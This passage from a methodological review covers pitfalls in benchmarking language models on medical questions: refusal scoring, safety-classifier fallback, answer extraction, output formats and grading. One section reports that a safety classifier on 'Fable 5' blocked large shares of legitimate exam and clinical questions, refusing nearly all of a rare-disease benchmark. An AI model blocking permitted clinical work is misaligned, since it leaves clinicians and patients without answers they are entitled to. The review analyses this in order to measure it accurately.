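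A comparison should give the share of all cases that each model rated more urgent than they were and the share it rated less urgent than they were. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, also count the replies that made no explicit recommendation, which would otherwise be counted in another category.

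Hedged replies are hard to classify. When Hua and colleagues typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT, it told the user to sit down, listed a dozen or so signs that would justify calling 911, named some common causes and ended with questions about the symptoms. Hua and colleagues think it should have asked the questions at that point, with brief safety advice. A scorer could classify the reply as self-care advice, an emergency warning or a request for information.

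In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician read 16 free-text triage replies without seeing the answer key or the verdicts of two LLM judges. In one reply, both judges found a recommendation to get care within 24 to 48 hours. The clinician found no recommendation and thought the patient needed urgent advice. For another reply, the judges marked the model correct, but the clinician again found no recommendation and thought deferring was appropriate. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it can't show how often such disagreements occur.

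### Claude Fable 5 on eight benchmarks

In the Fable 5 study, Okonkwo and colleagues examined refusals that leave no answer to interpret. They gave eight biomedical tests, four with text and four with images, to Fable 5, its predecessors Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and GPT-5. They sent each question once through the vendors' APIs, with no system prompt or worked examples, and scored the replies against fixed answer keys. They recorded every refusal as a separate outcome.

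Fable 5 refused 8.0% of the image questions and 12.4% of the text questions in MedXpertQA, 17.4% of MedQA, 20.0% of PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) and 41.5% of PathVQA (questions about microscope images). It refused 99.4% of RareBench, which asks for rare-disease diagnoses. The refusals on these six tests add up to 1,945, the total the researchers logged, so Fable 5 refused nothing on the two radiology sets. The paper's discussion mistakenly reports refusals on five tests. The other three models refused 0.4% or less of every text test, although Opus 4.8 refused 7% of one radiology set.

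On MedQA, Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions, answered 1,015 correctly and got 36 wrong. Counting the refusals as errors gives its raw accuracy:

$$\frac{1{,}015}{1{,}273} = 79.7\%$$

Leaving them out gives its answered-only accuracy:

$$\frac{1{,}015}{1{,}273 - 222} = \frac{1{,}015}{1{,}051} = 96.6\%$$

Blended accuracy counts a fallback model's answers to the refused questions. If the fallback model gets a share *f* of those questions right, the blended accuracy is

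$$\frac{1{,}015 + 222f}{1{,}273}$$

Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on the whole test. At that rate it would get about 211 of the 222 refused questions right, for a blended accuracy of 96.3%. The blended accuracy could range from 79.7%, if the fallback model gets every refused question wrong, to 97.2%, if it gets every one right.

GPT-5 scored 96.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 94.3%. Fable 5 is last by more than 14 points on raw accuracy but first by less than one point on answered-only or blended accuracy. That lead is too small to mean much, since the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5's answered-only score (95.3% to 97.5%) overlaps GPT-5's (94.8% to 96.9%). Fable 5 therefore looks either far worse than GPT-5 or about as good, depending on the scoring rule.

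The same calculation for the other text tests gives a similar reversal on PubMedQA but not on MedXpertQA:

| Fable 5 (%) | MedQA | PubMedQA | MedXpertQA text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 17.4 | 20.0 | 12.4 |
| Raw accuracy | 79.7 | 65.0 | 57.7 |
| Answered-only accuracy | 96.6 | 81.3 | 66.1 |
| Blended accuracy, estimated | 96.3 | 80.0 | 64.3 |
| Highest possible | 97.2 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Best raw score of the other models | 96.0 (GPT-5) | 76.6 (Opus 4.6) | 54.6 (GPT-5) |

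The blended figures assume that Opus 4.8 does as well on the refused questions as on the whole test. On MedXpertQA, Fable 5 leads under every rule for scoring refusals.

### What answered-only accuracy leaves out

Scoring each model only on the questions it answered means comparing models on different questions. Fable 5's 96.6% on MedQA covers 1,051 questions, while GPT-5's 96.0% covers all 1,273. If Fable 5 had refused the hardest questions, its score would overstate its accuracy on the full set.

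Most of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused were not hard. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, counting both refusals and wrong answers, and the other three models all answered the same 215 of those correctly. Fable 5 gave wrong answers to at most 36 of these 215, so it refused at least 179. This means that all three other models correctly answered at least 81% of the questions Fable 5 refused.

Opus 4.8 got at least 179 of the 222 refused questions right, which narrows the range for the true blended accuracy to 93.8–97.2%.

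We can't tell from the published totals which model did better on the questions that Fable 5 answered. GPT-5 got about 51 MedQA questions wrong. Up to 43 of those could be among the 222 that Fable 5 refused, which leaves between 8 and 51 errors on the other 1,051. GPT-5's accuracy on those 1,051 questions is therefore between 95.1% and 99.2%, compared with 96.6% for Fable 5. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats every other model on every benchmark once refusals are excluded. To support that claim, they would need to score all four models on the same 1,051 questions.

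The refusal rate depended heavily on the subject of the questions. Step 1 of the US licensing exam covers basic science, and later steps cover patient care. Step 1 questions made up 92.3% of the refusals on MedQA but 45.1% of the questions that Fable 5 answered. These shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 205 of 679 Step 1 questions (30%) and 17 of 594 later-step questions (3%). In July 2026, refusals would have lowered Fable 5's raw accuracy by about 30 points in a study that used only Step 1 questions, like the comparison of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini-Pro, and by about three points in a study of patient-care questions.

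In an older comparison, scoring only the answered questions widened an existing gap between two models. Roos, Martin and Kaczmarczyk (2024), in *Evaluating Bard Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Vision Against Student Performance*, asked GPT-4 Vision and Bard Gemini Pro 1,070 multiple-choice questions with images, in English and German. GPT-4 Vision left 172 unanswered (16.1%) and Bard Gemini Pro 44 (4.1%). GPT-4 Vision led by 12 points on all questions (56.9% to 44.6%) and by 21 points on answered questions only (67.8% to 46.5%). Even in the worst case for GPT-4 Vision, with all its missing answers wrong and all of Bard Gemini Pro's right, it would still have led by 56.9% to 48.7%.

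The missing answers in that study were not a random sample either. GPT-4 Vision skipped 27% of the German questions and 8% of the English ones. Of the questions it answered, it got 82.9% right in German and 58.6% in English. Students also did better on the German set, so the model disproportionately skipped the easier questions.

Not all of the missing answers were refusals. Google's system returned an internal error for all 44 of Bard Gemini Pro's, and it rated nearly all of the other prompts as a negligible safety risk. Roos and colleagues don't explain GPT-4 Vision's 172 missing answers. If a test records only "no answer", readers can't tell whether the cause was a safeguard or a server error, which a retry might have fixed.

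### Checking the rare-disease analysis

Okonkwo and colleagues looked for the cause of the RareBench refusals and reported that disease type was the strongest signal, but their evidence for this appears to come from the wrong run.

In the main run, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases. Six of the other seven replies were scorable. The researchers then sent the 1,115 refused cases again with more neutral wording. Fable 5 refused 1,011 of them and answered 104.

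The paper gives refusal rates for the four collections of cases that make up RareBench and attributes them to the original wording:

| Collection | Cases | Refusal rate | Refusals | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% | 622 | 2 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% | 315 | 54 |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% | 40 | 42 |
| MME | 40 | 85.0% | 34 | 6 |
| Total | 1,115 | | 1,011 | 104 |

The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, match the second run exactly. The original run can't have produced these rates, because all but seven of its cases were refused. The case counts also add up to 1,115, the number of cases in the second run, not RareBench's full 1,122.

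The error changes what the analysis shows. The refused RAMEDIS cases were mostly inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, and the answered HMS cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. Fable 5 treated those groups very differently in the second run, but in the main run it refused nearly everything, including at least 92% of the HMS cases. That left hardly any variation for disease type to explain.

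Okonkwo and colleagues also concluded that the wording of the prompt explained little. That holds for RAMEDIS, where only two cases changed outcome between the runs, but about half of the HMS cases changed. Each case ran only once with each wording, so the change could reflect the wording, random variation or an adjustment to the classifier between the two runs.

Fable 5's scores on RareBench are also easy to misread. The paper reports that its top-ranked diagnosis was correct in 0.36% of cases. This figure matches 4 correct out of all 1,122 cases, so it is a raw accuracy, although the paper describes it as covering only the six scored replies. Accuracy on those six would be 67%. Neither number is strong evidence of how well the model diagnoses rare diseases.

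Fable 5 ranked the correct disease first in 39.4% of the 104 cases from the second run, a higher rate than any other model achieved on the full set (20.9% to 27.7%). Its top ten included the correct disease in 47.1% of the 104 cases, a lower rate than any other model's on the full set (47.5% to 56.8%). The other models' scores cover a different mix of cases, so neither comparison shows which model is better.

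### Fallback in the apps, refusal in the API

Anthropic said in its launch documents that Fable 5 would pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of this. The API listed Fable 5 as the model for all 1,945 refusals. The researchers suggested that either the biology classifier was blocking far more than Anthropic had described or an undocumented safeguard was responsible.

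Anthropic's apps switch blocked requests to another model by default, but API customers have to configure this fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Without it, a blocked request comes back as a refusal. Okonkwo and colleagues used the API and do not mention turning fallback on, which would explain why it was missing. They also found that 39 of the 305 refused MedXpertQA text replies contained substantial clinical reasoning, and took this as a sign that something was blocking Fable 5's own output. Anthropic's page confirms that a classifier can stop a reply partway through.

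Anthropic "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked", according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026). The company's tests had shown that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and legitimate and harmful biology requests can look alike. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Such broad blocking makes the classifier the likely cause of most refusals in the study, including those on exam questions about physiology and pharmacology. It doesn't obviously explain the refusals on PathVQA, where Okonkwo and colleagues found no pattern in the refused questions.

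Testers who knew about the fallback had to decide how to score it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes their choices. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, counted Opus 4.8's answers and published blended scores. Vals AI, another tester, published both a blended score and one that counted refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's blended score was 93.18%, which ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, its score was 55.56% and its rank fell to 94th.

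Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.6% of all GPQA questions after Fable 5 refused them, which accounts for the 37.6-point difference. About four in ten of the correct answers in the 93.18% score were therefore Opus 4.8's. The two methods gave almost the same score (75.14% and 74.92%) on Vals AI's overall index, which has few questions in the blocked subjects.

People who used the apps got answers from either Fable 5 or its fallback model, Opus 4.8, and many of their health questions triggered the fallback. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 common health searches into Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June for *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*. The system passed 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate was 88.9% for questions about cancer, 95% for questions containing the word "survive" and zero for questions about treatment. Gemini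 2.5 Flash answered 218 of the 243 questions that had triggered the fallback.

The 48.6% rate may not hold for health searches in general. Adiniaev and colleagues took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which groups them by opening word, and they found that how a question is framed affects the rate.

Fallback can also mislead anyone who tests the apps by hand. After a switch, the app stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. A tester who enters ten vignettes in one chat could test Fable 5 on the first three and Opus on the other seven. The app labels each reply with the model that wrote it, and the tester should record that label. The classifiers also check what the model reads from memory, files and web searches, so something other than the vignette may trigger a block.

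### A score with a date on it

The July figures for Fable 5 were measured with a classifier that Anthropic has since replaced. The company rewrote the rules for which biology requests to block, retrained the classifier and released the new version in early August. Anthropic reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. It also changed the fallback model for biology from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so a blended score would now differ even if the classifier blocked the same questions.

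If refusals on MedQA fell by the same 85%, Fable 5 would refuse about 33 questions instead of 222. Its raw accuracy would rise from 79.7% to about 94%, with no change to the model. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic measured the drop in its products, not on exam questions.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September launch post for the next version, repeats the 85% figure but applies it only to how often the safeguards block harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, while the August post counted all biology-related fallbacks. Both figures come from Anthropic. No independent group appears to have published medical refusal rates for Fable 5.1 or Fable 5.2, so nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how either would do on MedQA under the three scoring rules.

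The August post lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the subjects that still go to Opus 5, so a vignette about poisoning or a dangerous virus might still trigger the safeguards. However, Anthropic says that ordinary health questions and clinical tasks should now get through much more often.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among the models with classifiers that can decline a request, so the problem isn't limited to the Fable models.

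Even one vendor's table can mix scoring rules for blocked tasks. In the benchmark table in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 post, the model scores zero for blocked tasks on a test of computer use. On most of the other tests, Opus models completed the blocked tasks, and their work counts towards Fable 5.1's score. Anthropic explains this in a note under the table.

### What to record and what to report

The stop reason saved with each reply shows whether the question was refused or the reply hit the token limit. Anthropic's API returns a refusal as a normal response, not an error, so a script that checks only for errors will miss it. Anthropic's developer guide says that a classifier block and the model's own refusal have the same stop reason. A separate category field shows which classifier, if any, blocked the request. Okonkwo and colleagues list the stop reason among the data they saved but not the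 category, which could have shown whether the biology classifier was responsible.

Tools also label refusals differently. Inspect, the testing software from UK AISI, reports a final refusal as "content_filter", so a script that searches for the word "refusal" could count every refusal in one tool and none in another. Inspect uses fallback models only if the evaluator names them.

Some models refuse in ordinary sentences and return a normal stop reason, so testers also have to read the text. Okonkwo and colleagues searched every reply for a fixed list of refusal phrases, which treats all models alike but can miss unusual wording. Two people should check a sample by hand. Adiniaev and colleagues had two reviewers check all 500 of their replies, and the reviewers disagreed on 26.

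The results table should give, for each model, the number of questions it declined, the number a classifier blocked and the number lost to technical errors after retries. A breakdown by topic also helps, because a rate can be 17% overall but 30% in one part of an exam.

Every model should also get all three accuracies, since each suits a different claim:

- **Raw accuracy** shows what a hospital gets if its software uses the API without a fallback.
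- **Blended accuracy** shows what a user of the app gets. The report should name the fallback model and the test dates.
- **Answered-only accuracy** comes closest to measuring medical knowledge, but only if the study also scores every model on the questions that all of them answered.

For models with no fallback, the blended and raw figures are the same. If the models rank in the same order on all three measures, refusals don't affect the conclusion. If the order changes, the researchers should state which measure matches their claim, and they should have chosen it before testing.

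Researchers should calculate the blended score from real answers wherever they can. Okonkwo and colleagues already have Opus 4.8's answers to all 1,273 MedQA questions, including the 222 that Fable 5 refused, so they could replace the 96.3% estimate with an exact figure without sending another request.

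## Output format and answer extraction

A model can answer a question correctly and still score zero because the scoring script can't extract the answer from its reply. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), a study of how terse prompts and replies affect cost and accuracy, compared GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,319 school maths problems. GPT-4o led by 54 points when the prompt asked for no particular format, but trailed by six when the prompt asked for the answer on a separate last line.

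### From free text to a score

The prompt usually requests a format, such as a last line that reads "Final answer: X". How closely a model follows it depends on its post-training. Some models open with a preamble, put the answer in bold or add the option's text after its letter. Others return the answer as labelled fields (JSON) inside a code block. A script then searches the reply for a pattern and compares the text it finds with the answer key. If it finds nothing, it usually counts the reply as wrong.

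Suppose a vignette describes a 58-year-old man with crushing chest pain and an ECG that suggests a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart. The question asks which artery is most likely blocked: A) left anterior descending, B) circumflex, C) right coronary or D) left main. The correct answer is C. The script extracts everything after "Final answer:" and marks the response correct only if that text is the letter C.

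| End of the reply | What the script captures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer: C | C | Right |
| Final answer: C) Right coronary artery | C) Right coronary artery | Wrong |
| `{"answer": "C"}` in a code block | Nothing | Wrong |

A doctor would mark all three replies as correct. The script finds the answer in the second reply but rejects it, so a count of unreadable replies would not include this failure.

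A looser extraction rule causes different errors. If the script takes the first standalone capital letter from A to D, it records a reply that opens with "A 58-year-old man" as A. If it takes the last one, it records a reply that ends with "C, or B if the circumflex supplies that wall" as B.

Researchers have to decide before testing whether a response that gives two answers deserves full marks, half marks (as in the Mayo Clinic study of breast classifications) or none, because an extraction pattern can't determine this.

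### Lost answers in open models

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in 36 open models on 15 tests of multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension and maths. Every prompt asked the model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. The study compared the script's verdicts with those of a language model that read the whole reply. That model agreed with human readers on 97.5% of 3,212 checked replies.

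The table shows how many points the script added to or took from each model's accuracy, and why.

| Model | Multiple choice, total | No answer found | Answer found, misjudged | Maths, total | No answer found | Answer found, misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −10.8 | −1.1 | −9.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
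| Qwen3 4B | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | −12.0 | −5.3 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | −10.3 | −2.6 | −7.7 |

On multiple-choice questions, the script barely changed Gemma 3 27B's score but lowered Qwen3 32B's by 24 points, which moved Qwen down 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. On MMLU, the script failed to find an answer in only 0.1% of Qwen3 32B's replies, yet the model's score fell by 27.9 points. A study that reported only how often the script found no answer would have missed this drop.

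Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute much of this kind of loss to wordy answers that follow the requested format but don't match the key, like the second reply about the blocked artery. A script that kept only the leading letter would probably have recovered much of the loss on multiple-choice questions.

Results for one model don't carry over to others in the same family. On multiple choice, Llama 3 8B lost 23 points, while the 70B version lost almost none. On a set of competition maths problems, the script found no answer in 92% of the 70B model's replies, compared with 18.5% of the 8B model's.

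Extraction often makes little difference, though. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, 26 of the 36 models lost less than two points because of the script.

### Lost answers in commercial models

Adeyemi and colleagues evaluated eight models, including four from OpenAI and Anthropic, on five tests with two prompts. One prompt told the model only to answer accurately and completely, and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning and a last line with the answer. In 45 of the 80 combinations of model, test and prompt, the answer-extraction script could parse fewer than 95% of the replies to the original questions.

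The table shows the four commercial models' recorded accuracy on GSM8K and on MMLU's science and maths subjects.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, no format requested | GSM8K, last line requested | MMLU science, no format requested | MMLU science, last line requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 91.5 | 32.1 | 71.2 |
| "GPT-5.4" | 90.8 | 96.9 | 62.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.4 | 95.1 | 33.1 | 65.8 |
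| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 97.1 | 34.1 | 80.4 |

The quotation marks are there because the identifier that the paper lists for "GPT-5.4" belongs to the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.

Both Claude models score very low on school maths in the first column but beat GPT-4o in the second. Asking for reasoning may account for some of the improvement, but in the Stanford test it added only 14 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on medical calculations. It is therefore unlikely to explain all of Sonnet 4.6's 61-point rise.

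The clearest case is Sonnet 4.6 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. When the prompt didn't request a format, the script could extract an answer from only 3.7% of the model's replies, and the model scored 1.0%, far below the 20% expected from guessing. When the prompt requested a final answer line, the model scored 88.2%. Deleting articles and prepositions from the questions raised the score under the first prompt to 6.0%, an apparent gain that Adeyemi and colleagues attribute to the script, not to better reasoning.

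GPT-4o had a larger false gain on the MMLU science questions. Its accuracy rose from 71.2% to 85.1% when the prompt told it to reason in clipped phrases instead of full sentences, but the share of its replies that the script could parse also rose, by 16.8 points.

The paper does not state the two readable rates, but its other figures put limits on them. A script can't mark an answer right without reading it, so it must have read at least 71.2% of the full-sentence replies. Among the models with apparent gains on this test, the highest readable rate for clipped replies was 96.9%. For GPT-4o's full-sentence replies, the rate was therefore at most 96.9 − 16.8 = 80.1%. Dividing recorded accuracy by the readable rate gives the accuracy on readable replies. With the highest possible rates, it is

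$$\frac{71.2}{80.1} = 88.9\% \text{ in full sentences}, \qquad \frac{85.1}{96.9} = 87.8\% \text{ in clipped phrases}$$

With the lowest possible rates, GPT-4o's accuracy on readable replies is 100% without clipped phrases and 96.7% with them. With either set of rates, it was slightly less accurate on readable replies when it used clipped phrases, so its 14-point gain came from replies becoming easier to read.

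Adeyemi and colleagues capped full-sentence replies at 400 tokens, so some replies may have been lost because they were cut off before the last line, not because of the script. They excluded a ninth model, Kimi K2.6, because its hidden reasoning used up the whole limit on at least 99% of questions when the prompt restricted its style, leaving no visible text.

### Structured data from clinical notes

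Hospital software often needs more from a model than a single-letter answer, such as a list of a patient's drugs and doses. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) tested seven small open models on about 105 notes from a critical care database. The models had to return the information in JSON, XML or YAML, three common data formats. The study checked only whether standard software could read the output, not whether the medical content was right.

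| Readable outputs, lowest to highest model (%) | JSON | XML | YAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract everything in the note | 60–100 | 39–62 | 23–52 |
| Extract one category, such as medications | 94–100 | 82–98 | 75–98 |

Output format can create or remove a gap between models, so a result in one format may not hold in another. When asked to extract everything, Qwen3-4B led Llama 3.2 3B by 21.5 points in JSON (95.3% to 73.8%) but trailed it by about two points in XML (39.3% to 41.1%).

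Ordinary clinical notation caused many of the errors:

- In JSON, models wrote a blood pressure of 128/68 or a dose of 300mg without the quotation marks that the format requires. They also left out commas between fields.
- In XML, the ampersand in "nausea & vomiting" broke the file, because XML reserves that character. Some models also used whole sentences as field names.
- In YAML, colons in copied text confused the software, as did the bracketed placeholders that replace patients' and doctors' names in anonymised notes.

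Some models also repeated a phrase, such as "Hepatic dysfunction", over and over. This accounted for 218 of the 221 cases in which the script could not extract any structured object. After allowing for length, physicians' notes caused more failures than nursing notes, probably because they pack lab values, units and symbols into short strings.

Larger models failed less often, and the largest had only 14 billion weights, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current flagship models fail. Any model that reads hospital notes will still encounter the same notation.

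### Whether a required format weakens reasoning

Software can prevent most format errors by controlling what the model writes, a technique called constrained decoding. At each step it blocks every token that would break the format. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token *i*, and $m_i$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a blocked one, the new probability is

$$p'_i = \frac{m_i\,p_i}{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}$$

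Constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the required format. The finished output is therefore always valid, but the model may also lose useful reasoning that doesn't fit the format. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that constrained decoding lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. Its tests also included DDXPlus, in which the model picks one of 49 diagnoses.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests and found faults in the original prompts. On Shuffled Objects, a puzzle about who ends up with what after a series of swaps, two prompts told the model to pick from four choices but listed seven. Some of the worked examples came from an unrelated task, and the format instructions changed from one task to another.

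In the repeat, accuracy still fell when the format applied from the first word. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 85.7% when it had to write everything in JSON, with a field for reasoning, and 93.4% when it reasoned freely and the software enforced JSON only at the end. When the first curly bracket could also trigger the switch to JSON, the software often cut the reasoning short, and the score fell to 61.9%.

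The cost was not universal. Qwen3.5-2B did better on Shuffled Objects with JSON from the start (61.7%) than with free reasoning first (50.5%).

The extraction method can determine whether a required format seems to help or hurt. On Shuffled Objects, Nguyen and colleagues extracted Qwen3-8B's answers from the same free reasoning in three ways. A script that looked for the phrase "answer is:" gave an accuracy of 56.4%. A larger language model that read the reply gave 89.2%, as did enforcing JSON at the end. When JSON was required from the start, the model scored 84.6%. That is 28 points better than free reasoning if the script extracts the answers, but almost five points worse with either of the other two methods.

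On DDXPlus, the extraction method affected the score more than the format constraint. Gemma 2 9B scored 53.0% with JSON from the start and 50.1% with free reasoning first, but only 22.9% when a second language model extracted the diagnosis from free text. The second model sometimes put an introductory phrase before a correct diagnosis such as "acute dystonic reactions", so the exact match with the answer key failed.

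A language model used as a parser may also correct the answers it extracts. In logs from the 2024 study, Nguyen and colleagues found that parsers removed stray hyphens and spaces from answers to a spelling task, which could turn a wrong answer into a right one. In a clinical test, a parser might change a paracetamol overdose of 10 g to the usual 1 g and hide a dangerous error.

Enforcing JSON at the end can also cause an answer to be recorded incorrectly. One model concluded that the answer was $52,500, but the JSON field contained 52. In a dosing question, a similar recording error would look like a thousandfold error by the model.

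Requesting a format in the prompt, without enforcing it, costs little if the model may reason first. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues averaged results over their 36 models under three instructions:

| Average accuracy (%) | Answer only | Reason, then a final line | No format requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.4 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K | 43.1 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 71.3 | 76.5 | 86.7 |

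Asking for a final answer line did not lower scores on multiple choice or maths, but forbidding any reasoning lowered maths scores by 30 points. On CoQA, where the final line had to quote the exact words from the passage, asking for it lowered scores by ten points. Researchers who want a diagnosis should therefore let models use their own wording and have graders decide whether it is equivalent to the reference answer.

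### When extraction can change a ranking

Extraction can reverse a ranking only if it loses more correct answers from the trailing model than the gap between the models. In the invented example, Model B trailed Model A by 183 questions, and the script failed to read 68 of Model B's answers. Even if all 68 were correct, Model B would still have lost. This check works only if the count also includes answers that the script read but scored incorrectly, which were the main problem for Qwen3 32B.

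Extraction errors are a greater risk in large automated tests than in studies where people judge the replies, like the Step 1 comparison. They also matter more when comparing models with similar scores, and when testing new models whose answer formats the script's author has not seen.

### A procedure for reading answers

The prompt should let every model reason first and then give its answer in a fixed place. For multiple-choice questions, a single letter on the last line is enough. For a dose, the model should give the number, unit and frequency separately, because free text such as "300mg bd" is harder to parse reliably.

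The large vendors' APIs also offer structured-output modes, which return JSON that fits a template the user supplies. If every model in the comparison has such a mode, researchers can use it with a reasoning field placed before the answer field. They should first run a pilot with and without it, because the mode may affect one model's accuracy more than another's. If any model lacks the mode, it is fairer to have every model give its answer on a plain last line. Refused or cut-off replies can still lack an answer.

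The extractor should work in layers:

1. Look for the requested format, and use the last match if there are several.
2. Remove bold marks, code blocks, brackets and option text.
3. Check that the result is a permitted value, such as a letter from A to D or a number with a recognised unit.
4. If it is not, try a short list of common alternative phrasings.
5. Flag anything still unresolved for a language model or a person to read.

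The check in step 3 is essential. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a trained reader model only where the pattern found nothing, agreement with the reference verdicts on multiple-choice questions rose only from 88.8% to 90.5%. When the model read every reply, agreement was 97.7%.

If a language model reads the unresolved replies, it should not see the answer key or the name of the model being tested. It should copy each answer word for word, and the script should check that the copied words appear in the reply. These steps help keep the model reading the replies from correcting a mistake or inventing an answer.

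Before scoring, two people should read a random sample of replies from every model, including replies that matched the extraction pattern. If they find no extraction errors in *n* replies from a model, its true error rate is probably below about 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 replies. After fixing an error, researchers should rerun the extractor on every model's replies. They should do this on pilot cases and freeze the extractor before the main test.

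Any reply that remains unreadable gets one repair request, with the same wording for all models. The request includes the model's reply and asks it only to restate its final answer in the required format. It should not repeat the case, because that would encourage the model to attempt it again. If the restated answer contradicts the original reply, the original counts.

The results should give three figures for each model: the share of answers the extractor could not read at first, the share it still could not read after the repair request, and the share it misread in the hand-checked sample. Publishing the extractor's code and the full replies lets others rescore the test without running the models again.

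## Grading the answers

The grading method can decide which model comes first. Sakib, Chisty and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public health questions. Gemini had the highest composite score, but its text resembled the reference answers least.

### What each method rewards

There are five main ways to grade a clinical answer. Researchers often combine two of them by having a clinician or a language model check the reply against a rubric that lists what to look for.

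| Method | What earns a high score | How a vendor's style can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer key | Matching the agreed option or value | A model that lists several diagnoses can lose to one that names a single diagnosis |
| Clinicians' ratings | Whatever the raters value in a reply | Raters see the length, tone and layout along with the medicine |
| Weighted rubric | Covering the listed points | Longer replies cover more points, and cautious ones collect points for warnings |
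| LLM grader | What the grading model accepts as a good answer | The grader may prefer its own vendor's replies, or longer ones |
| Text similarity | Wording or meaning close to the reference answer | Replies lose points for a different vocabulary or level of detail |

Grading against a fixed answer key leaves the least room for a reply's style to affect the score, but the result depends on the rule for replies that name several answers. Under the all-or-nothing rule that Rao and colleagues used, a reply that lists one diagnosis too many fails. A key also doesn't cover the explanation. In the ophthalmology study by Chen and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 scored 33 points higher than the other model on the key, but ophthalmologists found the two models' explanations much more alike.

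Text similarity is the weakest check on safety, because a reply that gives ten times the correct dose can differ from the reference answer by one character.

### One set of replies, two orders

Sakib and colleagues collected 59 questions and reference answers on 48 health topics from the CDC, the WHO, the NHS and the Mayo Clinic. They sent three models the same prompt at a temperature of zero and capped replies at 300 tokens. Software then scored each reply against the reference in four ways and combined the four scores into a weighted sum, the composite score.

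| Measure (0 to 1) | Weight | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching medical terms | 30% | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.066 |
| Text similarity | 30% | 0.488 | 0.538 | 0.518 |
| Factual consistency | 25% | 0.696 | 0.338 | 0.179 |
| Matching list items | 15% | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| Composite | | 0.340 | 0.271 | 0.229 |

Gemini came last on three of the four measures but had the highest composite score, because factual consistency added 0.17 to its total, compared with 0.08 for GPT-4 and 0.04 for Claude. The researchers tried four other sets of weights and got the same order each time, but every set gave factual consistency a weight of at least 20%. Judging from the component scores, GPT-4 would overtake Gemini only if that weight fell below about 8%. The order therefore depends mainly on whether the consistency measure is fair.

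That measure uses a language model trained to detect contradictions between two texts. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's more hedged replies may score as less contradictory even if they are less useful. For example, a reply such as "See a doctor if you are worried" contradicts almost nothing. Layout affects the score too, because the list measure relies on bullets, numbers and commas. No clinician graded the replies, so it is unclear whether Gemini's were safer or only vaguer.

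The text-similarity result is also weak. Gemini scored 0.05 lower than GPT-4, while a single model's scores varied between topics with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.19. GPT-4 was also more than two years older than the other models.

All the scores are low, and the best composite was 0.34 out of 1. The matching rules probably explain much of this, since they count "myocardial infarction" as a miss when the reference has "heart attack". Even when the researchers gave the models the reference text, the score for matching medical terms stayed below 0.10. A score that stays low when the model is given the answer is a poor measure of medical knowledge, though the paper attributes the result to the models' architecture.

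### Clinicians as raters

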